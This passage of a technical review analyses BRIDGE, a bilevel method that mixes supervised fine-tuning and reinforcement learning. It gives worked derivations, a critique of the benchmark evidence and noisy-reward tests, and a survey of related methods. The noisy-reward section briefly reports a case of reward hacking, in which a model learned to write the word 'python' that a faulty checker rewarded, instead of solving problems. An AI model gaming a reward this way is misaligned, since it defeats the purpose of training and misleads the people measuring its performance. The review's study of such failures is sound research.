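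Suppose that $J_{\mathrm{RL}} = -\tfrac12(u-1)^2$, where $u = \theta + w$ is a single number, currently 0.5. The RL objective is highest at $u = 1$. The gradient at 0.5 is 0.5, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the auxiliary copy moves to 0.55, where the gradient is 0.45. The RL pull on the adapter is the difference between these two gradients, 0.05. An exact follower would be at $u = 1$, where the gradient is zero, so the pull would be the full 0.5. Ordinary gradient mixing would also give 0.5, consistent with the earlier result that the exact penalty turns the relaxed problem into a weighted sum.

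The one-step version gives the adapter a tenth of the RL signal here, and this fraction equals the learning rate. At a rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, it would be one two-millionth. These fractions may not hold for a real network, whose RL objective may curve far more sharply in some directions. Optimisers such as Adam also rescale the gradients, which can make the step much larger than the plain formula implies. Still, unless these effects are very large, the adapter learns almost entirely from the SFT term.

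The same expansion shows what the RL term is trying to do. Its right-hand side is the gradient, with respect to $w$, of

$$-\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|\nabla_\theta J_{\mathrm{RL}}\|^2$$

The adapter therefore moves towards weights where the RL gradient is small, which include good solutions but also plateaus where the model almost always fails. In effect, the one-step version uses the squared-gradient penalty that Shen and colleagues rejected. BRIDGE is less likely to get stuck on a plateau because $\theta$ still follows the ordinary RL gradient.

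The problem arises, for example, when the success rate follows a logistic curve, $s = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, with a reward of 1 for success and no KL penalty. The RL gradient is then $s(1-s)$, which grows as $s$ rises from zero to one half and then shrinks, so the RL objective curves upward below one half. In that range, the auxiliary copy, which is one step ahead, has a larger gradient than $\theta$, so the difference becomes negative.

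| Success rate of the joint model | RL gradient | RL pull on the adapter, copy one step ahead (α = 0.1) | RL pull with an exact follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | −0.00065 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | about 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.00065 | 0.09 |

At a 10% success rate, the RL term pushes the adapter very slightly towards a lower success rate. If the expert trace is the successful answer, the SFT gradient is 0.9 in the opposite direction. The joint model would still improve, but none of that improvement would come from the cooperative gain.

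The Danskin-type result from the previous section also fails here, because the RL gradient at $\hat\theta$ usually isn't zero after one step. BRIDGE's update therefore omits the adapter's effect on the step. In the example with $u = 0.5$, the full derivative of the gain is 0.095, and BRIDGE uses 0.05. For small steps, the omitted part is as large as the part BRIDGE keeps.

Sampling noise adds a further error if the same rollouts are used to compute the step and to score the result, because a step fitted to a batch scores better on that batch than on new rollouts. The estimated gain would then be negative on average even where the true RL gradient is zero.

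### An auxiliary copy with its own training history

A separately trained copy gives a more natural comparison with RL alone. Both sets of weights start from the same model and learn from RL, but only one also learns from SFT, so the difference between them builds up over training and reflects the effect of supervision.

In the first iteration the two are identical, so the gain and its gradient are zero and the adapter's update is pure SFT. Write $g_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ and $g_{\mathrm{RL}}$ for the gradients with respect to $\theta$ at that point. After one small update, the gain is approximately

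$$\alpha(1-\lambda)\left(g_{\mathrm{RL}}\cdot g_{\mathrm{SFT}} - \|g_{\mathrm{RL}}\|^2\right)$$

The gain is positive if the supervised gradient raises the reward faster than the RL gradient does. This can happen when the RL gradient is small because the model rarely succeeds, while the expert traces point towards correct answers. If the supervised gradient is unrelated to reward, the gain is negative, because some of the update went into imitation. This is much closer to what Chen and colleagues mean by cooperation.

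If $\lambda = 1$, the two sets of weights receive identical RL updates and stay equal. The gain therefore stays at zero, the adapter does not change, and BRIDGE becomes ordinary RL, as Chen and colleagues say it should.

But the RL-only model still isn't equivalent to an independent RL run, because it includes the adapter, which has learned from the expert traces. It may also learn from rollouts from the joint model, which can contain solutions that SFT made possible. Both effects give the baseline some of the benefit of supervision, so the gain could understate SFT's contribution.

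The adapter's update also ignores how the adapter's earlier values affected $\theta$ and $\hat\theta$. The current weights depend on all of those values, because the adapter was part of each model when training computed the gradients for these weights. Accounting for this would require differentiating through the whole training run, with the memory requirements described in the previous section. BRIDGE instead treats both sets of weights as fixed and computes only how a change to the adapter would affect the two models now.

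This limits how useful the gain is as a training signal for the adapter. Suppose SFT has helped a great deal, and the joint model succeeds on a question 95% of the time, compared with 50% for the RL-only model. On the logistic curve, the RL gradient is 0.0475 for the joint model and 0.25 for the RL-only model. The RL pull on the adapter is the difference, about −0.20, which pushes both success rates down. Lowering $w$ by 1 would increase the gain from 45 to 61 percentage points, but the joint model's success rate would fall to 87% and the RL-only model's to 27%.

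Adding the SFT term doesn't fix the problem in this example. If the expert trace is the successful answer, the SFT gradient is only 0.05, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ the adapter's total gradient is about −0.08. In a real network, the adapter affects many questions at once, and their gradients may partly cancel, but nothing in the update ensures this.

### The two versions on a one-weight problem

We can follow BRIDGE from start to finish using the earlier example with one weight and one adapter value, whose sum is $u$. The RL objective, $J_{\mathrm{RL}} = -\tfrac12(u-5)^2$, is highest at $u = 5$, and the SFT objective, $J_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\tfrac12(u-8)^2$, is highest at $u = 8$. The table uses $\lambda = 0.5$ and starts every weight at zero. The learning rate is 0.001 for the full weights and 0.1 for the adapter, the same 1:100 ratio as the published rates. The first pair of results comes after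 133 updates, about the number in one of Chen and colleagues' runs.

| Method | Combined weight after 133 updates | RL objective | Combined weight in the long run | RL objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone, no adapter | 0.62 | −9.6 | 5.00 | 0 |
| BRIDGE with an exact follower | 6.50 | −1.1 | 6.50 | −1.1 |
| BRIDGE with a separate copy | 7.81 | −3.9 | 6.50 | −1.1 |
| BRIDGE with a copy one step ahead | 7.96 | −4.4 | 7.97 | −4.4 |

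The exact follower gives the weighted-sum solution, halfway between the two optima. Training with the separate copy $\hat\theta$ eventually reaches the same point, but slowly. At first $\hat\theta$ is close to $\theta$, so the gain has little effect and the fast-moving adapter takes the model almost to the SFT optimum. The RL signal strengthens only as the copy approaches its own optimum, and after 133 updates the copy still has most of that distance to go.

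With the one-step copy, the model stays permanently close to the SFT optimum. The RL gradient then keeps lowering $\theta$, and the adapter rises by the same amount to compensate.

The example's single weight can't represent a language model. A real adapter has a low rank, so it can't offset every change to $\theta$, and a real model's SFT and RL optima may lie close together. Still, the example suggests that over a short run both versions may behave much like fast supervised training of the adapter combined with slower mixed training of the model. The difference would matter mostly in longer runs.

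### Why beating RL is not guaranteed

The one-weight problem is a counterexample to Chen and colleagues' claim that maximising the cooperative gain ensures that joint training outperforms RL alone. In this problem, RL alone reaches the best possible value of the RL objective, while every version of BRIDGE ends at a worse value. The problem also satisfies the assumptions of the penalty theory better than any language model does, because both objectives are smooth, each has a single optimum, and there is no sampling noise.

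The algorithm could not guarantee more, because it maximises the gain together with the SFT objective. An update can reduce the gain and still be worthwhile if it makes the expert traces more probable. Even if the gain were the only objective, a positive gain would mean only that the joint model did better than the auxiliary copy with the same adapter. A guarantee would require comparing the joint model with a separate RL run that had no adapter and no expert traces, and neither version of $\hat\theta$ comes from such a run.

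BRIDGE can still outperform RL alone within a fixed amount of training. In the example, it is well ahead after 133 updates because supervision and the fast adapter change the model quickly. RL alone overtakes the separate-copy version after about 850 updates. Part of BRIDGE's early lead comes from the adapter's learning rate. If RL alone could also train an adapter at 0.1, it would reach 5 within the same 133 updates. An experiment that gave the RL baseline such an adapter could separate this effect from that of the cooperative gain.

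## How strong is the evidence for BRIDGE?

Chen and colleagues trained three open models with 3 to 8 billion weights (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B-Base) on mathematics problems. The training questions came from MATH, a set of about 8,500 competition-style problems, and the expert traces came from DeepSeek-R1. They measured accuracy on five benchmarks, MATH500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and the competition sets AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. They used greedy decoding, in which the model writes one answer per problem and always picks the most probable next token, except in a Pass@K test, which counts a problem as solved if any of K sampled answers is correct.

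The main result is the unweighted average of the five accuracies. BRIDGE scored 36.0 on Qwen2.5-3B, 24.7 on Llama and 49.9 on Qwen3-8B, which is 3.5, 2.8 and 4.0 points above the best competing method for each model. In the ICML version of the paper, the competing methods are two-stage training, a simple mixture of the two objectives, and published single-stage methods such as LUFFY, CHORD and SRFT, which differ in how they bring expert text into RL.

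The October 2025 version has the same three averages for BRIDGE, but a different set of baselines:

| Model | Untrained | SFT | RL alone | SFT, then RL | SFT and RL in alternation | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4 | 27.9 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 20.7 | 18.3 | 21.8 | 18.9 | 20.9 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 26.6 | 37.6 | 42.9 | 45.5 | 46.9 | 49.9 |

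BRIDGE comes first on all three models, and this consistency is the best evidence in its favour. SFT on the DeepSeek-R1 traces made the Llama model worse, and RL afterwards did not fully recover the lost performance. BRIDGE used the same kind of traces and gained 4.0 points.

Two-stage training may have been at a disadvantage on the smaller models. The October 2025 version limits these models' rollouts to 3,000 tokens, and Chen and colleagues note that SFT made the model's answers extremely long at the start of RL. An answer cut off before it states its result earns no reward. With Qwen3-8B the limit was 8,000 tokens, and two-stage training beat RL alone by 2.6 points. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence that the limit mattered.

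### A handful of problems make much of the difference

On Qwen2.5-3B, BRIDGE's average score in the ICML version is 3.5 points above the best baseline, but about 2.7 of those points come from about five problems on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Scores on these benchmarks move in steps of 3.3 and 2.5 points, which fits sizes of 30 and 40 problems. Because the average weights all five benchmarks equally, one more correct answer raises it by 0.67 points on AIME 2024 and 0.5 on AMC 2023, compared with 0.04 on MATH500.

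The comparison with RL alone is similar. The table converts the October 2025 version's percentages for Qwen2.5-3B into numbers of correct answers. These numbers were calculated for this report using the usual test set sizes, 272 problems for Minerva Math and 675 for OlympiadBench.

| Benchmark | Problems | RL alone | BRIDGE | Difference | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 500 | 322 | 331 | +9 | +0.4 |
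| Minerva Math | 272 | 72 | 65 | −7 | −0.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 182 | 195 | +13 | +0.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 1 | 4 | +3 | +2.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 16 | 19 | +3 | +1.5 |
| Total | 1,517 | 593 | 614 | +21 | +3.7 |

Six problems account for 3.5 points of BRIDGE's 3.7-point gain in average score. On the three larger benchmarks, BRIDGE gained 22 correct answers and lost 7, which raises the average by about 0.2 points. On Minerva Math, it did worse than RL alone, two-stage training, and alternating between supervised fine-tuning and RL.

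Some of the 3.7-point gap could be due to chance. If the two models' answers were independent, the gap's standard error would be about 2.8 points. The true standard error is probably smaller, because both models answer the same problems and tend to get the same ones wrong, but calculating it would require the results for each problem.

Counting every problem equally gives a steadier comparison, in which BRIDGE beat RL alone by 1.4 points on Qwen2.5-3B, 2.0 on Llama and 3.0 on Qwen3-8B. Across all three models, it gave 96 more correct answers out of 4,551, a lead of 2.1 points with a standard error of about 1 point. The BRIDGE-trained models are therefore probably better at these problems than the RL-trained ones, but by less than the headline averages suggest.

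That calculation accounts only for chance in which problems the benchmarks include. Training is also random, since a different order of questions or set of rollouts produces a different model. Researchers usually measure this variation by repeating each run with several random seeds. Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so each number in their tables may describe a single trained model.

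The October 2025 version gives some idea of the possible variation. It reports averages for Qwen2.5-3B after one, three and six epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training data:

| Method | 1 epoch | 3 epochs | 6 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 24.1 | 26.5 | 27.9 |
| RL alone | 14.8 | 17.5 | 32.2 |
| SFT, then RL | 33.4 | 28.5 | 32.2 |
| SFT and RL in alternation | 13.0 | 30.8 | 33.4 |
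| BRIDGE | 32.3 | 33.3 | 36.4 |

The score for two-stage training fell by almost five points and then regained most of them. Its score after one epoch was higher than both its final score and the best baseline that the ICML version lists for this model. Keeping the best checkpoint instead of the last one would have narrowed BRIDGE's lead to about three points.

RL alone was still improving steeply at its last measurements, gaining nearly 15 points between the third and sixth epochs. It may therefore not have finished learning, although Chen and colleagues interpret the curves as showing that it converges to the same result as two-stage training. A longer run would be needed to tell whether BRIDGE reaches a higher level than RL or only reaches the same level sooner, as it did in the one-weight example of the previous section.

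### What the ablations show

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to see how much that part contributes. The most relevant one here removes the adapter's objective, which lowers the average on Qwen3-8B from 49.9 to 40.3, below the 42.9 of RL alone. This 9.6-point drop is far larger than the gaps between methods and is hard to attribute to a few competition problems.

The ablation shows that training the adapter matters, but not why, because it removes the supervised term, the cooperative gain and the fast-learning adapter weights together. The result would look much the same if the gain contributed nothing and fast supervised training of the adapter accounted for the whole effect, which the analysis in the previous section suggests could happen over a short run. Removing only the gain would separate the two explanations.

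The alternating baseline, which takes an RL step and then an SFT step on one set of weights with no adapter, scored 46.9 on the same model. This simple way of combining the two signals did 6.6 points better than BRIDGE without its adapter objective. The adapter and everything that comes with it add 3.0 points over alternation.

Chen and colleagues also varied the mixing weight $\lambda$ on Qwen3-8B. From $\lambda = 0$ to $\lambda = 1$, the five averages were 37.6, 47.2, 49.9, 49.0 and 42.9, with the best at $\lambda = 0.5$. Using both signals clearly beat using either one alone. The top two settings differ by only 0.9 points, less than the gain from solving two more AMC problems, so the best value could lie anywhere in a fairly wide range.

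The averages at $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$ are identical to the scores of the SFT and RL baselines, respectively. The match at $\lambda = 1$ is expected, because BRIDGE then reduces to ordinary RL. But at $\lambda = 0$, BRIDGE would train both the adapter and the model's own weights on the expert traces. This differs from the SFT baseline, so one would expect at least a slightly different score.

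The October 2025 version tests only two adapter settings. A rank of 32 with a scaling factor of 16 averages 49.9, and a rank of 16 with a scaling factor of 32 averages 49.5. The scaling factor controls how strongly the adapter affects the model. Both rows have the same scores on MATH500, OlympiadBench and AMC 2023, which is unusual for two separate training runs. Elsewhere, the same version gives the main setting as 16 for both rank and scaling factor, which matches neither row. The second row also lists 16.0 for AIME 2024, although no whole number of correct answers out of 30 gives 16.0%. The 9.0 for two-stage training on Qwen2.5-3B has the same problem.

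### Time and memory

BRIDGE took less time than two-stage training on both models for which Chen and colleagues report training time and average memory use per GPU. They trained the smaller model on four A100 GPUs and the larger on eight MI300s.

| | RL alone | SFT, then RL | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, hours | 6.1 | 12.3 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, memory (GB) | 52.2 | 45.9 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, hours | 38.5 | 39.1 | 33.5 |
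| Qwen3-8B, memory (GB) | 50.7 | 60.8 | 67.4 |

BRIDGE's time savings over two-stage training are 44% and 14%. On the larger model, it uses 11% more memory than two-stage training, which is described as modest in the October 2025 version of the paper, and 33% more than RL alone.

On Qwen3-8B, BRIDGE also finished sooner than RL alone. The algorithm itself can't explain this, because each BRIDGE update does everything an RL update does and more. Training time depends heavily on rollout length, and Chen and colleagues attribute the slowness of two-stage training to the long answers that SFT teaches. The time savings may therefore be quite different with shorter expert traces or another token limit.

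### Differences between the versions

Chen and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on 8 September 2025 and the second on 16 October. A version titled *Learning Useful Supervision for Reinforcement Learning in Reasoning Models* then appeared on the ICLR 2026 website, and the ICML version returned to the original title. Several changes between the October and ICML versions affect how much confidence the results deserve.

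The ICML version omits the alternating baseline, the strongest one on both Qwen models in the October version. Its scores there, 33.4 and 46.9, are higher than those of any baseline in the ICML version. Including it would reduce BRIDGE's margins on these models from 3.5 and 4.0 points to 2.6 and 3.0. BRIDGE's average lead across the three models would then be 2.8 points, whereas the ICML abstract reports more than three. The ICML version does, however, include a related ablation with periodic SFT.

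Chen and colleagues report the same Qwen2.5-3B results in both versions but describe the training differently. The October version lists two training sets, MATH and the smaller LIMR (1,300 problems), and a batch size of 64. According to its scores by epoch, the 32.2 for RL alone comes from the sixth epoch. The ICML version describes two epochs on MATH with a batch size of 128. The October version also gives two different averages for BRIDGE on this model, 36.0 in the main results and 36.4 in the comparisons of epochs and costs. The five benchmark scores average 36.0.

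A third difference between the two versions is which model produced the transfer results. Chen and colleagues report that a model trained with BRIDGE on mathematics also did better on code and science questions, without any training on them. This would be valuable evidence that the method teaches more than a style of solving competition problems. But they give the same figures for Qwen3-8B in one version and for Qwen2.5-3B in the other. The figures can't be right for both, and until Chen and colleagues clarify which model produced them, they are weak support for transfer in either. This problem doesn't affect their experiments on logic puzzles, which use BRIDGE to train on a different kind of task.

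These problems mean that a reader can't reconstruct the Qwen2.5-3B experiments from the published descriptions, though they don't show that the main comparisons are wrong. The promised code would therefore help more than usual. There seem to be no public reviews, replies from Chen and colleagues or independent replications. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, the survey cited earlier, describes BRIDGE as SFT training only the adapter to refine the optimum that RL has found. That summary fits the exact bilevel problem but not the algorithm.

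### Does BRIDGE resist noisy rewards?

In the ICML version, Chen and colleagues flipped 20% of the rewards at random. The average score of Qwen2.5-3B trained with RL alone fell from 32.2 to 13.9, slightly below the untrained model's 14.4. They report that BRIDGE remained robust. Their explanation is that flipping each reward with probability $p$ multiplies the expected cooperative gain by $1-2p$. At 20% noise the factor is 0.6, so the expected gain shrinks but keeps its sign.

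The same is true of plain RL. If the true reward $R$ is 0 or 1 and the checker reports $\tilde R$, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R \mid R] = p + (1-2p)R$$

Substituting this into the policy gradient gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = p\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] + (1-2p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big]$$

The first term on the right is zero because the probabilities of all answers sum to one, which leaves the original gradient times $1-2p$. The KL penalty isn't scaled, but at $\beta = 0.0001$ this hardly matters. The scaling therefore doesn't explain why noise would hurt RL more than BRIDGE, and a gradient that keeps its direction shouldn't leave a model worse than before training.

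Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a similar result for GRPO. They allow different rates for the two kinds of error and define $J$ as one minus the sum of the two rates, so $J = 1-2p$ when the rates are equal. In their model, accuracy rises towards 100% whenever $J$ is positive, with noise affecting only how fast, stays constant when $J$ is zero, and falls when $J$ is negative. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model also used in the BRIDGE experiments, to write Python programs, and its accuracy started to fall as $J$ crossed zero.

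The slowdown can be larger than $J$ alone suggests. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, it normally gives extra weight to questions that the model rarely solves. Random flips raise that standard deviation and take away much of the extra weight. With 20% flips, the formula of Rad and colleagues leaves 60% of the signal on a question with a 50% success rate, 41% at a success rate of 10%, and 15% at 1%. Applied to their equation for the speed of learning, the same noise makes the climb from 10% to 50% take about 1.9 times as long. (These numbers are this reference's own calculations from their formulas.)

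A slowdown of that size could matter a lot in a run of fixed length. In the October 2025 version, RL alone had reached only 17.5 halfway through its six epochs. If noise halved the speed of learning, a full noisy run would end near 17.5, which would explain most of the fall. It would not explain a final score below the untrained model's, but the benchmarks are so small that the remaining 3.6 points could be partly chance. In any case, the noise would slow the RL terms in BRIDGE too.

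Expected gradients also don't capture the variance in real training. Suppose the model fails all five attempts at a question, so correct rewards would give no gradient. If each reward has a 20% chance of being flipped, at least one wrong answer is rewarded in 67% of such groups, and the update makes that answer more likely. These errors cancel out over many groups, but a short run may have too few groups for that.

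*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) separated these effects in experiments on code by flipping the rewards of a whole group together in some runs and flipping each rollout's reward independently in others. When a whole group flips, a group of failures still has identical rewards and produces no gradient. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that group flips of up to 15% left the best validation reward within 2 points of a clean run, while flipping 10% of individual rollouts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

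The 18-point fall in Chen and colleagues' RL baseline is within the range that other studies have found, but it is at the severe end for 20% noise and may depend on the details of their setup. Gupta and Joshi report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.0% on MATH500 when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. A Llama model in the same study collapsed at 30%. Another study, which used a KL penalty and no clipping, found losses between 0.2 and 30.7 points, and a short test suggested that clipping would have recovered about 6 points. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the optimistic results, arguing that supposedly wrong labels in earlier work were often correct. Even so, Gupta and Joshi give its loss on MATH500 as 9 points when every label was wrong.

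A simpler explanation for BRIDGE's robustness to noisy rewards is that the expert traces stay correct when the rewards are wrong, so the SFT part of the update is unaffected. At $\lambda = 0.5$, 20% noise reduces the expected weight of the RL terms from 0.5 to 0.3, which has the same effect on the balance as lowering $\lambda$ to 0.375. In the $\lambda$ tests on Qwen3-8B, performance changed little around the middle of the range. SFT alone, which uses no rewards, scored 27.9 on Qwen2.5-3B, twice the score of RL with noise. Any method that keeps training on expert traces should have the same protection, including the plain weighted sum and the alternating baseline. BRIDGE's robustness is therefore evidence for the cooperative gain only if BRIDGE withstands noise better than those methods do.

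RL can also compensate for noise without expert traces. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates the two error rates from a small set of answers known to be right or wrong, then uses them to remove the bias from the gradient. In one test on programming problems, this raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 9.0% to 10.5%, but a small Llama model gained only 0.1 percentage points.

Random flips are an unusual kind of error. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based mathematics checkers mostly fail by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. On MATH500, one such checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Errors that a model can learn to exploit are more dangerous. In one experiment they cite, a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% because the model learned to write the word instead of solving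 the problem. Supervision from expert traces might discourage such a shortcut, or the reward for the shortcut might outweigh the supervision. Testing with random flips can't show which would happen, because a model can't learn when a random error will occur.

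## What else can the leader control?

BRIDGE's leader controls an adapter, whose effect RL can cancel if it trains for long enough. In other bilevel methods, the leader controls a reward, the training data, written feedback, or the balance between SFT and RL. These choices are harder for the follower to undo because they change what it learns from, not just its starting weights. Unsourced derivations and worked examples below are original to this reference.

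### A reward learned from expert answers

Sixteen months before BRIDGE appeared, Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, had already tied an SFT objective to the solution of an RL problem. Their leader learns a reward function $r_\psi$ with adjustable weights $\psi$:

$$\max_\psi\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_E}\big[\log \pi_\psi(z\mid x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi_\psi = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[r_\psi(x,z)\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

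The leader searches for a reward under which the best policy would match $\pi_E$, the distribution of expert answers. This is inverse reinforcement learning, so called because it infers a reward from behaviour. It doesn't require an automatic check of whether answers are correct.

The leader's gradient follows from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, whose logarithm is

$$\log \pi_\psi(z\mid x) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid x) + \frac{r_\psi(x,z)}{\beta} - \log Z_\psi(x)$$

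The first term does not depend on $\psi$. The gradient of $\log Z_\psi(x)$ is $1/\beta$ times the reward gradient averaged over the follower's own answers. The full gradient is therefore

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_E}\big[\nabla_\psi r_\psi(x,z)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\psi}\big[\nabla_\psi r_\psi(x,z)\big]\Big)$$

Each update raises the reward of expert answers and lowers the reward of answers that the policy generates. When the two distributions match, these effects cancel and the reward stops changing. The calculation needs no second derivatives because the formula for $\pi_\psi$ already accounts for how the follower responds to the reward. But the generated answers must come from a policy that is optimal for the current reward, so an exact method would have to run RL to convergence after every reward update.

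Li and colleagues propose alternating between reward updates and policy updates. To save computation, they train the reward once on all the data in their experiments, then train the policy once. The reward therefore learns to separate expert answers from the starting model's, and is not updated as the policy changes.

In the example with three solutions, suppose the pairs solution is the only expert trace and each solution has its own adjustable reward, starting at zero. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a uniform reference policy, the first gradient is +1.33 for the pairs and −0.67 for each of the other two. The correct formula loses as much reward as the wrong trace because the demonstrations don't show which other answers are correct.

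This leader can change the follower's optimum, and with an unrestricted reward it can choose that optimum freely. Setting $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ makes any policy $\pi$ the best response, provided the reference policy gives some probability to every answer that $\pi$ writes. The leader then picks the policy with the highest likelihood, which is also the target of ordinary SFT. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, describes the method as SFT with the added constraint that the policy must be optimal under some reward. That constraint rules out nothing unless the reward is restricted.

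Li and colleagues do limit it in one small example, where rewards must lie between 0 and $R$. With three possible answers and one demonstrated, the best policy gives the demonstrated answer a probability of

$$\frac{e^{R/\beta}}{2+e^{R/\beta}}$$

This is about 79% for $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, whereas SFT would push it towards 100%. The other two answers keep about 11% each. (The paper's table lists twice that for each, so its probabilities add up to more than one.) A limited reward preserves some of what the model knew before, which could help when demonstrations are few or poor. SFT with a KL penalty might do the same.

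The survey gives another argument for learning a reward. Errors from imitation can grow with the square of the answer's length, while a policy trained on its own answers can learn to recover from them. This advantage exists only if the policy copies the expert imperfectly, since a perfect copy would have no errors to compound.

A cheaper version by Li and colleagues drops the separate reward model and trains one set of weights with the gradient

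$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\big]$$

If the model's answers are freshly sampled, the second term is zero because the probabilities of all answers sum to one, which leaves the plain SFT gradient. Unlike SFT, the practical algorithm reuses each batch of sampled answers for many updates and applies a logistic function that shrinks the update once the model clearly favours the expert's answer. Any gain over SFT must come from these two changes.

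The gains were modest. On Zephyr-7B, which had already been through SFT, the average over six benchmarks rose from 59.48 to 61.03 with the best of four settings and to 59.85 with the worst. SPIN, an earlier self-play method that amounts to the same algorithm with less frequent sampling, reached 61.02. Li and colleagues tested the version with an explicit reward on a 1.4-billion-parameter model, where it scored higher than SFT on an outside reward model that had also been used to select the training examples.

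*From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) solves a similar problem exactly for data with Gaussian noise. Its follower maximises a learned reward plus an entropy bonus of strength $\tau$. If the reward for predicting $\hat y$ when the truth is $y$ is $-u(\hat y - y)^2$, the leader's best choice is $u = \tau/(2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The best penalty is therefore milder when the data are noisier. In a synthetic test, a network trained with the optimal reward learned the mean and variance faster than one trained by ordinary maximum likelihood, but only matched it on held-out likelihood. A tie would be expected, since ordinary training already maximises likelihood directly.

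For reasoning models, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes solving the bilevel problem directly as too computationally demanding, and instead alternates reward updates with GRPO updates. The learned reward can score individual tokens, which gives RL more detailed feedback than a single score for the final answer.

### Which examples to learn from

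A leader can also choose the follower's training data. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, use this to protect a model's safety training, which later fine-tuning can damage. The leader gives each fine-tuning example $z_i$ a weight $\sigma_i(\omega)$, and both levels are SFT problems:

$$\min_\omega\; \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M \ell\big(\theta^*(\omega); z^{\mathrm{safe}}_i\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(\omega) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \sigma_i(\omega)\,\ell(\theta; z_i)$$

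The loss $\ell$ is the average negative log-probability per token. The follower fits the weighted fine-tuning data, and the leader adjusts the weights so that the resulting model also fits a separate set of safe answers.

The solver is a value-gap penalty method with the same structure as BRIDGE. The main weights $\theta$ learn from both datasets, while an auxiliary copy $\hat\theta$ learns from the fine-tuning data alone. For a sampled example $z_j$, the leader's update is

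$$\omega \leftarrow \omega - \alpha\big[\ell(\theta; z_j) - \ell(\hat\theta; z_j)\big]\nabla\sigma_j(\omega)$$

If safe data have made an example harder to fit, the bracket is positive and the example's weight decreases. Comparing the two models therefore evaluates each example separately, which BRIDGE's cooperative gain does not do for expert traces.

The weights can move the follower's optimum when examples conflict. If one prompt appears with a safe reply at weight 0.9 and an unsafe reply at weight 0.1, an idealised model learns to give them probabilities of 90% and 10%. But if each prompt appears only once, a model with enough capacity can fit every reply perfectly under any positive weights, so changing the weights does not move the optimum.

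Most of SEAL's experiments use a version that needs less computation. It assumes that some model fits all the data with almost no loss, which lets it drop $\hat\theta$ and use $\ell(\theta; z_j)$ by itself. Under that assumption, the leader could only choose among models that fit all the data. This version's update also lowers the weight of examples that are merely difficult, because it has no second loss to subtract. SEAL gains real influence in its last stage, when it discards the lowest-ranked examples and fine-tunes a model on the rest.

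In the main test, Shen and colleagues mixed 90,000 ordinary instructions with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones and kept the top 80%. GPT-4 compared the answers of models fine-tuned on 80% of the data with those of a model fine-tuned on all of it. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SEAL won an average of 61.1% of comparisons over three test sets, while a random 80% of the data won 52.6%. On Merlinite-7B, the figures were 64.7% and 55.0%.

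Much of the safety benefit can come from fine-tuning less. On Merlinite-7B, fine-tuning on a random 20% of the data improved the safety win rate by 15.2 points over full fine-tuning, and using SEAL's best-ranked 20% improved it by 14.5. SEAL did somewhat better on ordinary instructions, gaining 4.7 points compared with 2.9 for random selection. SEAL took 17 hours, including training the ranking, whereas random selection took 3.

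### Rewriting the expert traces

Choosing among fixed traces does not help if they all suit the model badly. In *Learning to Adapt SFT Data for Better Reasoning Generalization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce DART, in which the leader is a model that rewrites the traces. They state the problem as choosing a rewriter that maximises the follower's performance on reasoning tasks after SFT on the rewritten traces. The leader therefore optimises reward and the follower does SFT, which reverses the order in BRIDGE.

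Solving the problem exactly would require running SFT to evaluate each rewriter. Sun and colleagues consider this infeasible, so they train the rewriter with RL on a substitute reward. This reward multiplies a score for a correct answer by two penalties, one for words to which the original model assigns low probability and one for shortcuts such as answering without real reasoning. DART then rewrites the dataset, filters it and runs SFT once. The leader has great influence because the follower would reproduce almost any text it was given, but the leader gets no feedback on how its text affects the trained model.

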